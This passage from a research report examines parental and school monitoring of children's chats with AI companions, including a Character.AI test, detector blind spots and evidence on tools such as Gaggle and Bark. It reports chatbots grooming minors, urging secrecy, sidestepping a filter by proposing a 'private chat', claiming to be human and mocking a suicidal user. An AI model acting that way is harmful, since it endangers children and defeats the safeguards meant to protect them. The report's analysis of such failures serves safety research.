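| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

All the replies in the first row came from characters presented as adults. In some, the character praised the child heavily, called the relationship special, or told the child to hide it from parents. Others presented romance between adults and children as normal, and some simulated sexual acts.

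The total works out at one harmful reply every four and a half minutes, but this isn't the rate an ordinary teenager would meet. The researchers chose characters likely to appeal to each child, spent most of their time with the more responsive ones, and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. They also counted each reply separately, so one bad conversation could add many to the total. Still, the test shows that these conversations were possible on accounts registered to minors, even after the child had stated an age, which was a serious failure however often it happened in ordinary use.

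Two of the celebrity chatbots in the test imitated Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan. Character.AI told the Washington Post that users had created both and that it had removed them. Removing individual characters does little about the rest, and anybody could publish a new one. When the researchers published their own chatbot, it became available immediately, with no apparent safety review.

The platform's filter blocked some of the most explicit replies but not the long conversations that led up to them. After one block, a character urged a 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. When another character asked a 13-year-old her age, the platform stopped her from typing it, so the conversation lacked one of the facts that a monitor would most need.

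Common Sense Media also tested Character.AI and saw serious harms across all of its testing, along with some positive behaviour. Studies of Replika, a companion app, suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), sexual misconduct made up 16.3% of Replika's harmful behaviour, and relational transgressions, which include control and manipulation, made up 25.9%. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), an analysis of user reviews, found 23 reviews with complaints about the role-play feature, mainly about its potential misuse with minors. These figures cover only complaints and harmful incidents, so they don't show how common such behaviour is among all conversations.

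A later benchmark, *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), tested seven leading models behind many chatbots with 500 prompts about risks to children. Depending on the model, between 2% and 58% of responses were unacceptable. But in the grooming prompts, the user was someone trying to harm a child with the AI's help, while the prompts written as if by a child covered topics such as emotional dependence and mental illness. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model would keep a romantic role-play with a teenager from turning sexual over several hours.

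### Which warning signs carry over to a machine

Much of a chatbot's behaviour in the Character.AI test resembled grooming between people, but the same words can mean something different when a chatbot writes them.

| Sign | Does it carry over to a chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Telling the child to keep the relationship secret | Yes, and a harmless companion has little reason to do it |
| Discouraging contact with friends or family | Yes |
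| Presenting an age gap as normal | Yes, although the character's age is fictional |
| Praise and talk of a special bond | Only weakly, because many harmless companions are affectionate by design |
| Moving to a more private channel | The words appear, but there may be nowhere to go |
| Planning to meet | The words appear, but no meeting can take place |

The last row could cause many false alarms. In one conversation, a chatbot playing a superhero agreed to text a 14-year-old its address for a film night. A detector trained on chats between people would probably treat this as an urgent warning, which would be right for a human but not for a character who can't meet the child. A monitor for chatbots should give more weight to secrecy and isolation, which can affect the child's real relationships even though the character is invented.

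Some signs have no close equivalent in the older collections, so detectors trained on decoy chats could not have learned to recognize them. For example, several Character.AI chatbots insisted that they were real people, and some sent notifications urging the child to come back.

The user's age also matters, because the same romantic role-play may be acceptable for an adult and harmful for a 13-year-old. A parent's app can store the child's age, but a chatbot company may have only a false birthdate. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes an LLM system that infers from the conversation whether a user is a minor. The system had a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 90%, compared with 83% and 88% when the researchers asked Gemini directly. It could help a company apply stricter rules to minors, but it would still miss about one in ten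 of them, and it does not detect grooming.

No published study appears to have measured how well any detector recognises grooming by a chatbot over a whole conversation. The YouthSafe test by Yu and colleagues comes closest, but it covered single exchanges and grouped grooming with other risks.

A proper test of keyword triggers would need both sides of complete conversations, including many with harmless romance and fantasy. It would also need agreement about where harmless role-play ends, which may be hard to reach. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had a second parent rate replies to 30 of their prompts, the two parents agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 78% of the time.

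A teenager may also tell a chatbot about a human groomer. In the Character.AI test, the 13-year-old told a character presented as a therapist that she had lied to her parents to visit an adult man she had met online. The character praised the plan. A monitor could help here, since the danger is physical and a parent could still act. But a detector trained to find a predator in the chat would be unsuited to this case, because the predator is someone the teenager describes. An LLM judge would need instructions that named this kind of disclosure, as it would for other reports of harm by someone else.

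## What a monitor can see in a conversation with an AI companion

A monitor can judge only the text it receives, and a parents' app may receive just one side of a conversation with an AI companion. Without the other side, even good software can mistake a harmless story for an emergency or miss a real one.

### How an outside service gets the text

A third-party monitor has six main ways to get the text of a conversation. The table shows what each can provide at best, and many products collect less.

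| Route | Chatbot's replies | Earlier turns | Voice and images | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement keyboard | No | Only what the child typed after installation | No | Other keyboards and other devices |
| Android accessibility permission | Yes, in supported apps | Only text that has appeared on screen | Mostly not | iPhones and computers |
| Screen capture | Yes, if visible | Only if visible at the time | Images yes, speech no | Anything off screen, and usually iPhones |
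| Browser extension | Yes | Yes, if the page loads them | Images possibly, speech rarely | Phone apps and other browsers |
| Managed school account | Yes, if the school gets the logs | Usually | Depends on the logs | Personal accounts |
| Access from the chatbot company | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the company shares | Other companies' chatbots and unlinked accounts |

iPhones don't normally let one app read another's screen, so some vendors offer a replacement keyboard that records what the child types. Paredes (2025), in *How Parents Can Monitor AI Companion Apps*, says that the keyboard from BrightCanary, a monitoring company, works in every app on a child's iPhone, including AI companions. But for most services, BrightCanary captures only the child's side. Parents who pay for its text-message plan also get the texts their child receives. Bark's *FAQ* says that its premium plan also covers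 texts sent and received on iPhones, and that it scans up to 60 days of old messages during setup. A parent could therefore have both sides of a chat with a classmate monitored, but only one side of a chat with a companion.

A child can also easily avoid a monitoring keyboard by switching to another one or talking to the chatbot aloud. According to BrightCanary's *Why does the app say my child's keyboard may have an issue?*, the app warns parents when the keyboard has sent nothing for 24 hours. Parents can't tell from the warning whether the child switched keyboards or typed nothing that day.

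The same problem affects the largest study of what children type to chatbots. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed text from 3,363 American children whose parents had installed a monitoring app made by Aura. Six of the nine authors work for Aura. The children could turn the app's keyboard on or off at any time, so a gap in the data could mean that a child had stopped using chatbots or had only turned off the keyboard. The researchers suspect that children were more likely to turn it off for explicit or risky conversations, which the monitor would then miss.

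Android phones allow more monitoring. An app with accessibility permission, which Android provides for tools such as screen readers, can read the text that other apps display. Other software takes screenshots and extracts the text. AirDroid, another monitoring company, says that its Android app detects both sent messages and replies in ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The app can also take a screenshot when a keyword matches. The company's guide, *How to Monitor or Detect Risky ChatGPT Activity for Kids* (Carter, 2026), acknowledges that the product can't monitor AI chats on iPhones, doesn't show parents full conversations and misses risky ones that contain none of the preset keywords. Bark (2025) announced that it monitored ChatGPT on Android phones and on its own phone, but only in text chats.

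Three chatbots are a small share of the AI apps children use. Maheux and colleagues found 88 in their data. They analyzed app-days, each consisting of everything one child typed into one AI app on one day. On 48% of app-days, the child used ChatGPT as a tool, for example for homework. A monitor that supports only the best-known chatbots would therefore cover much of the ordinary use but less of the role-play, some of which took place on apps such as PolyBuzz and CHAI.

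A browser extension can read both sides of a conversation on a web page but not in the same chatbot's phone app. A school may be able to get complete logs for accounts it manages, but not for a companion that a student uses through a personal account at home.

The chatbot company has the fullest record of a conversation, but even that needs interpretation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them as files exported from ChatGPT. These files store a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply. The researchers kept only one branch. A monitor that did the same could miss a message that a teenager sent and then rewrote. An export also contains only messages sent before it was requested,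 so live alerts would need a continuous feed from the company.

Some services deliberately show parents very little. Benny (2025), in *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Kids?*, says that Aura reports which AI apps a child uses and whether the tone is becoming more negative, but not the messages themselves. It also notifies parents when a child sends 15 or more messages to a chatbot that Aura considers high-risk. Maheux and colleagues found that children sent at least 27 messages on a quarter of all app-days, so a regular user of such a chatbot would probably set off that alert quickly. The alert protects the child's privacy but doesn't show whether the conversation was dangerous.

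### How it differs from texting a friend

Aura's *Kids Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Sex and Romance* (2025) reports that children's messages to AI companions average 163 words, compared with 12 for a typical text to a friend. But Maheux and colleagues, using data from Aura's app, found an average of only 8.7 words per message. If the 163-word figure were right, a single message would often contain enough context to interpret it.

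Aura's figure covers only companion apps, while the later study covered all kinds of AI app. This difference can't fully explain the gap between their figures, because the study included companion apps and the highest average it recorded was 124 words. Perhaps Aura counted everything a child typed in one sitting as a single message, but it didn't define "message" in its announcement. Aura also sells monitoring, so it benefits when chatbot use looks unusually intense. The study's figure is safer to use and suggests that most messages to chatbots are as short as texts.

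The amount of fiction differs more clearly. In the study, a language model labeled 42,355 app-days by theme and could give each one several themes.

| Theme | Share of app-days |
|---|---:|
| Using AI as a tool | 62% |
| Violence | 15% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% |
| Other role-play, neither sexual nor romantic | 9% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% |

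"Violence" includes punching and killing in stories. There were 6,460 app-days with violence and only 1,292 with support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness. If a keyword trigger flagged all of them, at most one flagged app-day in five would include such support, and most of that support would presumably concern ordinary worries. A narrower list of keywords would do better, but words such as "kill", "die" and "blood" appear in both horror stories and suicidal messages.

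False alarms from fiction are likely more common for younger children. Violence appeared on 15% to 24% of app-days among those under 12, compared with 6% to 8% at ages 16 and 17. Parents entered the ages, and some are clearly wrong, since eight users were listed as one year old. The families had also chosen to pay for monitoring, so the exact shares may not apply to children in general.

Aura reports that 36% of conversations with companion apps involve sexual or romantic role-play. This is compatible with the lower shares in the table, which cover every kind of AI app. The 36% figure is probably the better guide for a monitor designed for companion apps.

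Ignoring all fiction would be a mistake, though. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some young people may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help directly. One adult in Moore and colleagues' study started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A monitor that labelled the whole conversation "fiction" at the start and ignored the rest would have missed that change.

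### Separating statements from stories and songs

Nobody seems to have measured how many of a monitor's false alarms come from role-play alone. Moore and colleagues came close by writing rules to separate what people meant from what they quoted or imagined. An LLM judge applied the rules to 391,562 messages, reading three earlier messages along with each one.

A message counted as suicidal only if it expressed the user's own present or future wish to die or seriously hurt themselves. The rules excluded figures of speech such as "I died laughing", statements about the past and text meant for somebody else. For example, a song lyric about hanging should not count. The rules for violent thoughts also excluded video games, fiction and role-play. The researchers revised the instructions many times to help the judge distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

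Two researchers then read every message that the judge had flagged as suicidal or violent.

| | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by the researchers | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicidal thoughts | 81 | 69 | 85% |
| Violent thoughts | 133 | 82 | 62% |

The 85% is impressive because only about one in 5,700 messages, counting the chatbots' replies, was confirmed as suicidal. Careful instructions can therefore keep false alarms low even when genuine statements are very rare. The figure for violence may be lower because imagined violence is harder to separate from real threats, but Moore and colleagues don't say how many of the 51 rejected flags came from fiction.

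The judge's sensitivity is unknown. To maximise precision, the researchers accepted a flag for these two categories only if the judge scored it at least nine out of ten. They checked for missed cases of suicidal thoughts in just ten randomly chosen messages. The rules would also exclude "I nearly killed myself last month", which most parents would want to know about. The participants who gave their ages were over 30, so the results don't show how accurately the judge would classify a 14-year-old's messages.

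### What the chatbot's replies add

A chatbot's safety message can set off a keyword trigger by itself. If a teenager shares a sad poem and the chatbot suggests the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline as a precaution, a trigger that scans both sides of the conversation will match "suicide". A more cautious chatbot will cause more of these false alarms.

But reading the chatbot's replies can also catch something that the software misses in the teenager's messages. When Carter tested AirDroid's app with a sensitive word that had spaces between its letters, the app missed the message but sent an alert when ChatGPT's reply spelled the word normally. This was a company's test of its own product, and Carter doesn't report how often it worked.

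A monitor could avoid some of these false alarms by recording who wrote each message. It could then treat a safety message as a sign that the chatbot had detected possible risk, and look at what the teenager wrote before it. This wouldn't help when the chatbot doesn't respond safely.

The chatbot's replies can themselves be dangerous, as with the sexual role-play described in the previous section. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated 20-turn conversation between a middle-aged man and a companion presented as a therapist. After he disclosed passive suicidal thoughts, the companion mocked his drinking, laughed at him and told him his wife was disappointed. A keyboard monitor might have caught the disclosure, but it would not have recorded the companion's replies. The evaluation still classified the risk as "recognized" because the suicidal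 risk was named elsewhere in the conversation. A monitor that checked only whether the chatbot had mentioned suicide would have made the same mistake.

A chatbot's replies may be harder to judge than a user's messages. Moore and colleagues compared the judge with the majority view of three human raters on small samples. The raters agreed with eight of the judge's ten flags for a user's suicidal thoughts, but with only three of its ten flags for a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Ten messages are too few for a reliable estimate, but a vendor shouldn't assume that a judge will work as well on a chatbot's messages as it does on teenagers'.

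### One exchange read three ways

In this invented example, a 15-year-old is acting out a prison escape with an AI companion. The teenager has written "I can't do another week of this", "Will it hurt?", "I don't want my sister to find me" and, most recently, "Okay. Tonight, then." The companion's replies describe a high wall, a river below it and a guard who is the prisoner's sister.

| What the monitor reads | Reasonable verdict | Reason |
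|---|---|---|
| The last message only | No flag | It could refer to anything |
| Everything the teenager typed | Urgent flag | It reads like a suicide plan with a time |
| The whole conversation | No flag | Each line fits the escape story |

The second verdict is a false alarm, though a clinician who saw only those four lines would probably be worried too. A keyword trigger with the four-entry lexicon used earlier would flag nothing in any of the three versions. That would be the correct result here, but only because none of the lexicon's phrases appeared.

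Suppose that, just before the last message, the companion asks whether they are still talking about the story, and the teenager types "not really". The whole conversation now calls for an urgent flag. A keyboard monitor would record "not really" but not the question that gives it meaning. It would send an urgent alert in both versions, though only this one warrants it, and the parent could not tell which version had occurred.

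If the companion then offered a suicide helpline, the keyword trigger would finally match, provided it scanned the companion's replies. The alert would be correct, but it would be sent only because the companion had responded well.

### Risk that builds over many turns

Real conversations also show that context can make words more or less alarming. Wang and colleagues, who collected Chinese group chats about suicide for *SuiChat-CN*, describe one person who used the words "die" and "suicide" after losing a game. A friend's next message made the reason clear, and experts rated the risk as low. Another person mentioned "salt", meaning drugs, and wanting to "leave". Neither word sounds alarming alone, but the surrounding messages expressed a lasting sense that life was meaningless, and the experts rated that person as high risk.

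Of the high-risk excerpts, 37.6% contained only indirect signals of this kind. The true share may be higher, because the researchers found the excerpts by searching for a list of direct and indirect terms, and would have missed any conversation that used none of them.

When Wang and colleagues removed context, several of the best models lost only about three to six F1 points out of 100 and a few other models improved, though the researchers call context essential. Context would probably matter more in conversations with an AI companion, where the topic could also be homework, a joke or a horror story.

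Timing made a clearer difference. The researchers showed eight models only the first 30% of each conversation, then gradually more. The models could recognise harmless conversations early, but they often missed suicide attempts until they had seen most of the text. Part of this delay is unavoidable, since software can't detect a statement before someone makes it. A monitor therefore has to keep checking after the opening messages. The excerpts covered an hour at most, so they can't show how well a model would follow a teenager's decline over several weeks.

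For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists from Stanford to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Testers posed as teenagers and talked to the chatbots about 13 mental health conditions. The chatbots generally responded well to a single explicit statement about suicide or self-harm. They did much worse in longer conversations where the testers scattered warning signs over several messages. The assessment calls this problem "missed breadcrumbs".

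In one conversation, a tester who had already described symptoms of psychosis said she had built a tool that could predict the future. Gemini responded enthusiastically and asked how it worked. In another, a tester mentioned vomiting after meals, and Meta AI suggested this could be a sign of disordered eating. When the tester said it was only an upset stomach, Meta AI dropped the concern. Claude did better when a tester mentioned an impulsive tattoo, trouble concentrating and a sudden wish to leave school. It connected the three and kept urging the tester to talk to an adult.

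The assessment gives examples but no miss rate, and all four companies have since released newer models. It also tested how chatbots reply, which is a different task from monitoring. An LLM judge doesn't have to keep a user happy and can be told to look for a pattern, so it might notice signs that a chatbot missed. But the chatbots usually had the earlier messages and still failed to connect them, so giving a judge the whole conversation may not be enough to find scattered signs, though it is necessary.

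Very long conversations are also a practical problem. The longest in the study by Moore and colleagues had 5,067 messages. A judge that reads only the last few messages could easily miss the point where a story began or stopped being fiction. A summary of the earlier text could also mislead it, for example by recording the prison escape but leaving out "not really".

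## What monitoring in schools and families has shown

American schools and parents have used monitoring software for years, so there is some record of what happened after real alerts. Most of it covers emails, school documents and text messages, and very little covers chatbots. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) cites a survey in which nine out of ten secondary school teachers reported that their schools monitored students online, and identifies 14 companies selling the service in 2024. Even a correct alert can leave a child worse off if adults respond badly, so evidence that alerts are accurate doesn't show that they help.

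### False alarms in Lawrence, Kansas

The best public count of false alarms comes from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which began monitoring school accounts with software called Gaggle in November 2023. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) analysed data that the Associated Press had obtained through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

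The officials judged a little over a third of the alerts to be correct. That is much better than the 14% precision of the hypothetical monitor at the start of this report, but the figure covers everything Gaggle looks for, including nudity and threats of violence. The precision of its suicide alerts alone could be higher or lower. Officials can also misjudge an alert, for example if a student who is at risk denies it.

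Some of the mistakes were basic. Gaggle flagged photography students for nudity and deleted their pictures from their school accounts. Students who had kept copies could show that the alert was wrong. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

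School officials answered that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That could be true even with so many false alarms. If "dozens" meant 50 threats in the same ten months, about one alert in 24 would have concerned an imminent threat, and a school board might reasonably accept the other 23. Anne Costello, a board member, called the software a trade-off "for the greater good". But the officials who counted the threats were also defending their decision to use the software, and no outside clinician appears to have checked those threats.

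It is unclear whether anyone at Gaggle read the alerts before the district received them. Education Week (2021) reported that Gaggle used trained reviewers to decide which flagged content merited an alert. O'Daffer and colleagues, who relied on companies' websites, put Gaggle among the eight companies without a human review team. If reviewers did screen the Lawrence alerts, the software's precision before review was lower than a third.

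Figures like these are rare because vendors keep their false alarm rates private, and schools don't always release their own. In Lawrence, student journalists requested records about Gaggle and ManagedMethods, the similar product that replaced it. The district wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests. A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the district had not acted in good faith when it failed to respond in time, and later ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026).

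### The students nobody flagged

The Lawrence figures can't show how many at-risk students Gaggle missed. Three researchers at RAND described the same gap for school monitors in general in a TIME essay, *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024). They knew of no study that had followed up flagged students to see whether they were really at risk, or that had looked for at-risk students the software had not flagged.

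That still appears to be true at the end of 2026. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in January 2025 that there was not enough data to judge how well these tools identify students at risk. In November 2025, Burke and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no alert system for phones or school devices had been independently validated in the peer-reviewed literature. Two studies from 2026 looked for missed cases, but neither tested a product that a school or parent can buy. One tested a research lexicon on teenagers' phones, and the other tested the classifier inside the Ash chatbot.

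A school could estimate how many at-risk students its monitor misses by asking students about suicidal thoughts in a confidential survey and comparing their answers with the monitor's flags. This would be difficult because the researchers would have to link answers to names and act quickly if a student was in danger. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that, when its software detects possible risk, asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours. Those records could show how many flags were wrong, but not how many at-risk students the software never flagged.

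Monitoring sometimes finds a student whom nobody else would have found. According to K-12 Dive, RAND's longer report on the subject describes a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have detected. Such cases are a good reason to study monitoring properly, but a handful of them can't show how often alerts add to what teachers and parents already know.

Vendors' counts of lives saved are also weak evidence of how well monitoring works. A Gaggle spokeswoman told Education Week that the company had saved 1,408 lives in a year. Gaggle based that count on reports from school districts, flagged content containing a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. A student who writes down a plan needs help urgently, but McHugh and colleagues found that most people who express suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. The risk is higher for people with a plan, but still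 far too low to count each one as a life saved.

### Bark alerts that predict other Bark alerts

*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) is a study of Bark's school software by researchers from Bark and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. It compared 227 students who had set off a severe alert with 1,135 who had not. The researchers matched each student who had set off an alert with five others at the same school who had similar amounts of online activity.

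A severe alert meant that a trained reviewer had confirmed that a student wrote about an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. The researchers looked at each student's earlier alerts in eight milder categories, such as depression, cyberbullying and profanity. Students with alerts in at least five categories had about 79 times the odds of a severe alert, compared with students who had none.

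But the outcome in this study was itself a Bark alert. The researchers had no hospital records, so they could not tell who had attempted suicide. They showed that students who set off many kinds of Bark alert are more likely to set off a serious one later. This may be partly because these students were getting worse, since depression alerts had the strongest association of any single category. It may also be partly because some students write freely about their lives on school accounts, which gives the software more chances to raise every kind of alert. A suicidal student who wrote nothing about it on a school account could have been in the comparison group.

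The paper also reports that Bark's severe alerts are more than 95% accurate. The figure is for Bark's own software, and, as with the invented monitor, accuracy is a poor guide to precision when real cases are rare.

The number of severe alerts gives a better idea of how much a school monitor might miss. Bark's free school tools covered more than 5 million children at the time. If the 227 students were all the severe cases among them in ten months, that would be about one child in 22,000. Burke and colleagues cite survey data in which 9% of high school students reported a suicide attempt. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of Bark's students were younger and the matching may have excluded some cases. Still, the gap is so large that most students who attempt suicide probably write nothing explicit about it on a school account. They might disclose more to an AI companion, but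 the monitor would need access to those conversations.

### Involuntary examinations and arrests

In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye found from officers' statements at public school board meetings that these led to 72 cases under the Baker Act, about one for every seven alerts. The Act is a state law that lets authorities have people examined against their will if they may be a danger to themselves or others.

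An examination shows that somebody thought the child might be in danger, not that the child was, and some of the other alerts may have led to useful help without one. The 14% figure is therefore not the alerts' precision. The 72 examined children could include some whose lives the alerts saved and some who were frightened for no good reason. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging. Unless we know how the 72 children fared, the number is weak evidence for or against Gaggle.

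Police can become involved without a school deciding to call them. Paige and colleagues found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available to read them. O'Daffer and colleagues found that two of the 14 companies, Gaggle and Netsweeper, reported contacting the police themselves outside school hours when they thought it necessary.

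The harm from a false alarm can be severe. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican in a chat linked to her school email. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

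Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the software was only partly responsible for what happened. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the incident as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". That is a fair point about the arrest, but Gaggle sells to schools that must follow such laws, so it can expect some of its false alarms to reach the police.

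In a similar case in Florida, a 13-year-old boy at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand used a school device on 26 September 2025 to ask ChatGPT "How to kill my friend in the middle of class". Gaggle immediately alerted a police officer at the school, according to Futurism's *13-Year-Old Arrested for Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend*. The boy said he was "just trolling" a friend. NDTV reported that the Volusia County Sheriff's Office confirmed it had arrested him and booked him into the county's juvenile facility.

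Gaggle correctly reported what the boy had typed, and most parents and teachers would want somebody to ask him about it. A simple keyword trigger could have caught the same sentence. Whether he meant it was impossible to tell from that sentence alone, and reading ChatGPT's reply might not have helped. The alert was correct if "risk" means a message that an adult should follow up, but probably a false alarm if it means a child who intends to hurt someone.

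The consequences depended heavily on where the boy lived, and the same alert in another county might have led to a talk with a counsellor. The sheriff's office described the incident as "Another 'joke' that created an emergency on campus" and urged parents to talk to their children. That same month in Volusia County, police reportedly arrested a 15-year-old on felony charges after Gaggle flagged a written shooting threat on a school laptop (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1215*). That student also said the threat wasn't serious. A year earlier, the county's sheriff had published the mugshot of an 11-year-old accused of making a threat (ABC News, *Florida sheriff fed up with school shooting hoaxes posts boy's mugshot*, 2024).

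Students can also get into trouble over words they never sent. A student journalist in West Palm Beach told Lurye that two classmates had typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert, another school monitoring program, had recorded it, and the students "were taken away like five minutes later". Amy Bennett, Lightspeed's chief of staff, said the product lets understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive" by finding early signs of self-harm, bullying, violence or abuse.

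Monitoring may even stop a student from getting help. The students suing the Lawrence school district allege that Gaggle often intercepted emails in which students asked teachers or counsellors for help (*Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, Lawrence Journal-World, 2025). The case was still going on in July 2026.

### What parents did after an alert

The evidence from families is more encouraging, but it comes almost entirely from parents who already thought the alert might be right. Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 American parents who had recently received a suicide alert from the MMGuardian app about their child (average age 14). For 32% of them, the alert was the first sign that the child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. This finding is probably the best argument for these apps, since many young people never tell their parents about suicidal thoughts.

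About 70% of the parents looked at the alert within five minutes. Most responded in ways that clinicians would recommend, such as telling their child they loved them and asking what was wrong.

| What parents did | Share of parents |
|---|---:|
| Asked directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the child's time alone | Nearly half |
| Searched for or locked up dangerous items | About a third |
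| Limited the child's use of a phone or device | Nearly a third |
| Limited the child's time with friends | Just under 10% |

Locking up medicines or weapons can reduce the risk of suicide. Taking away a phone may sometimes be necessary, but Burke and colleagues warn that a child may see it as punishment and be less willing to confide in a parent again. A teenager who relies on a chatbot for support could also lose the place where they talk about their problems.

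About 72% of parents said the alert had brought them closer to their child, but about a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust in them. Nobody surveyed the children. More than half of the parents began the survey on the day they saw the alert, so many of the answers about closeness may describe a single conversation. The effect on trust could take longer to appear, particularly if a teenager had not known how closely the app monitored them.

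The precision of MMGuardian's alerts can't be calculated from this study, because the researchers deliberately used a screening question to exclude parents who felt no concern after reading one. Parents who thought the alert was silly also had little reason to volunteer. Of the 290 parents who completed most of the survey, 217 (75%) were at least a little concerned, but because of this selection, that percentage isn't the alerts' precision. A parent's concern also doesn't establish that the child is at risk.

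The children in the study were not typical either. About two-thirds were already receiving mental health treatment, and more than half of the parents had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves. Real risk was therefore probably much more common among these children than among teenagers in general, so an ordinary family using the same app should expect a larger share of its alerts to be false alarms.

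Even these parents reported an average of about 15 suicide alerts each since subscribing, although a few parents with up to 200 raised the average. For 69 parents, the latest alert was the first they knew of any risk, but only 50 of them were receiving their first suicide alert from the app. The other 19 had apparently received at least one before without concluding that their child might be at risk. The earlier alerts may have been false, or the parents may have learned to ignore them. MMGuardian's count of more than 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk is no more informative, because it is an unverified count of what the software flagged.

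### Did GoGuardian Beacon reduce suicides?

The strongest claim for any school monitor is about GoGuardian Beacon, which checks students' online activity for signs of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, measured actual deaths, unlike the Bark study. It compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with those in 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar rates before the COVID-19 pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties.

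The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (Beacon counties after − Beacon counties before) − (other counties after − other counties before)

Suppose both groups began with 10 suicides per 100,000 young people, and the rate then rose to 11 in the other counties but fell to 8.1 in the Beacon counties. These rates are invented to match the 26.4% difference. The estimated effect would be (8.1 − 10) − (11 − 10) = −2.9, or 2.9 fewer deaths per 100,000. This calculation removes any constant difference between the two groups. It gives the effect of Beacon only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the program.

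The preprint's comparison may well reflect differences other than the use of Beacon. Schools chose whether to buy Beacon, and those that bought and kept using it may also have hired counsellors or taken other steps to prevent suicide. Schools reopened at different times during the pandemic, which could also have affected young people's mental health. The national 988 crisis line opened in July 2022, and AJMC (2026) notes that states where more people used it may also have had other mental health programmes. The preprint adjusted for demographic and regional differences but could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

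An effect this large is also hard to believe unless Beacon covered most young people in those counties. A county's suicide rate includes young people in private schools and in districts that don't use the software. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and caused the whole 26.4% difference, it must have prevented about 53% of the suicides among those it covered. If it covered less than about a quarter, it couldn't have caused the whole difference even if it had prevented every suicide among them. Some benefit is possible, but a reduction of more than half would be remarkable for software that can only alert an adult to check on a student.

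According to the preprint, "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) repeated that caution in its announcement but also wrote that the findings "strongly suggest" tools like Beacon may help prevent suicide. The work is credited to "researchers" in one place in the announcement, but a footnote begins "We analyzed", so the company was probably involved. It is safest to treat the preprint as company research until its funding and its authors' ties to GoGuardian are clear.

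The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* repeats GoGuardian's claim without that caution, as a 26% lower youth suicide rate in counties that use its software. It also describes Neosho, Missouri, where an average of two students a year died by suicide before the district adopted Beacon. The company credits its work there with reducing the number to zero. With an average of two deaths a year, a year with none would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Several such years in a row would be much less likely, but a district may buy monitoring after an unusually bad period, when the number of deaths would probably have fallen anyway. A vendor can also choose which of its customers to publicize.

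A better test would introduce the software in randomly chosen schools first and compare them with schools still waiting for it. Because suicide is rare, this would take a very large number of schools, so researchers might have to measure suicide attempts or whether students received help instead. The test would also need recent data, because GoGuardian now advertises that Beacon oversees students' use of AI, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of the period the preprint covers.

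### Who gets more of the alerts

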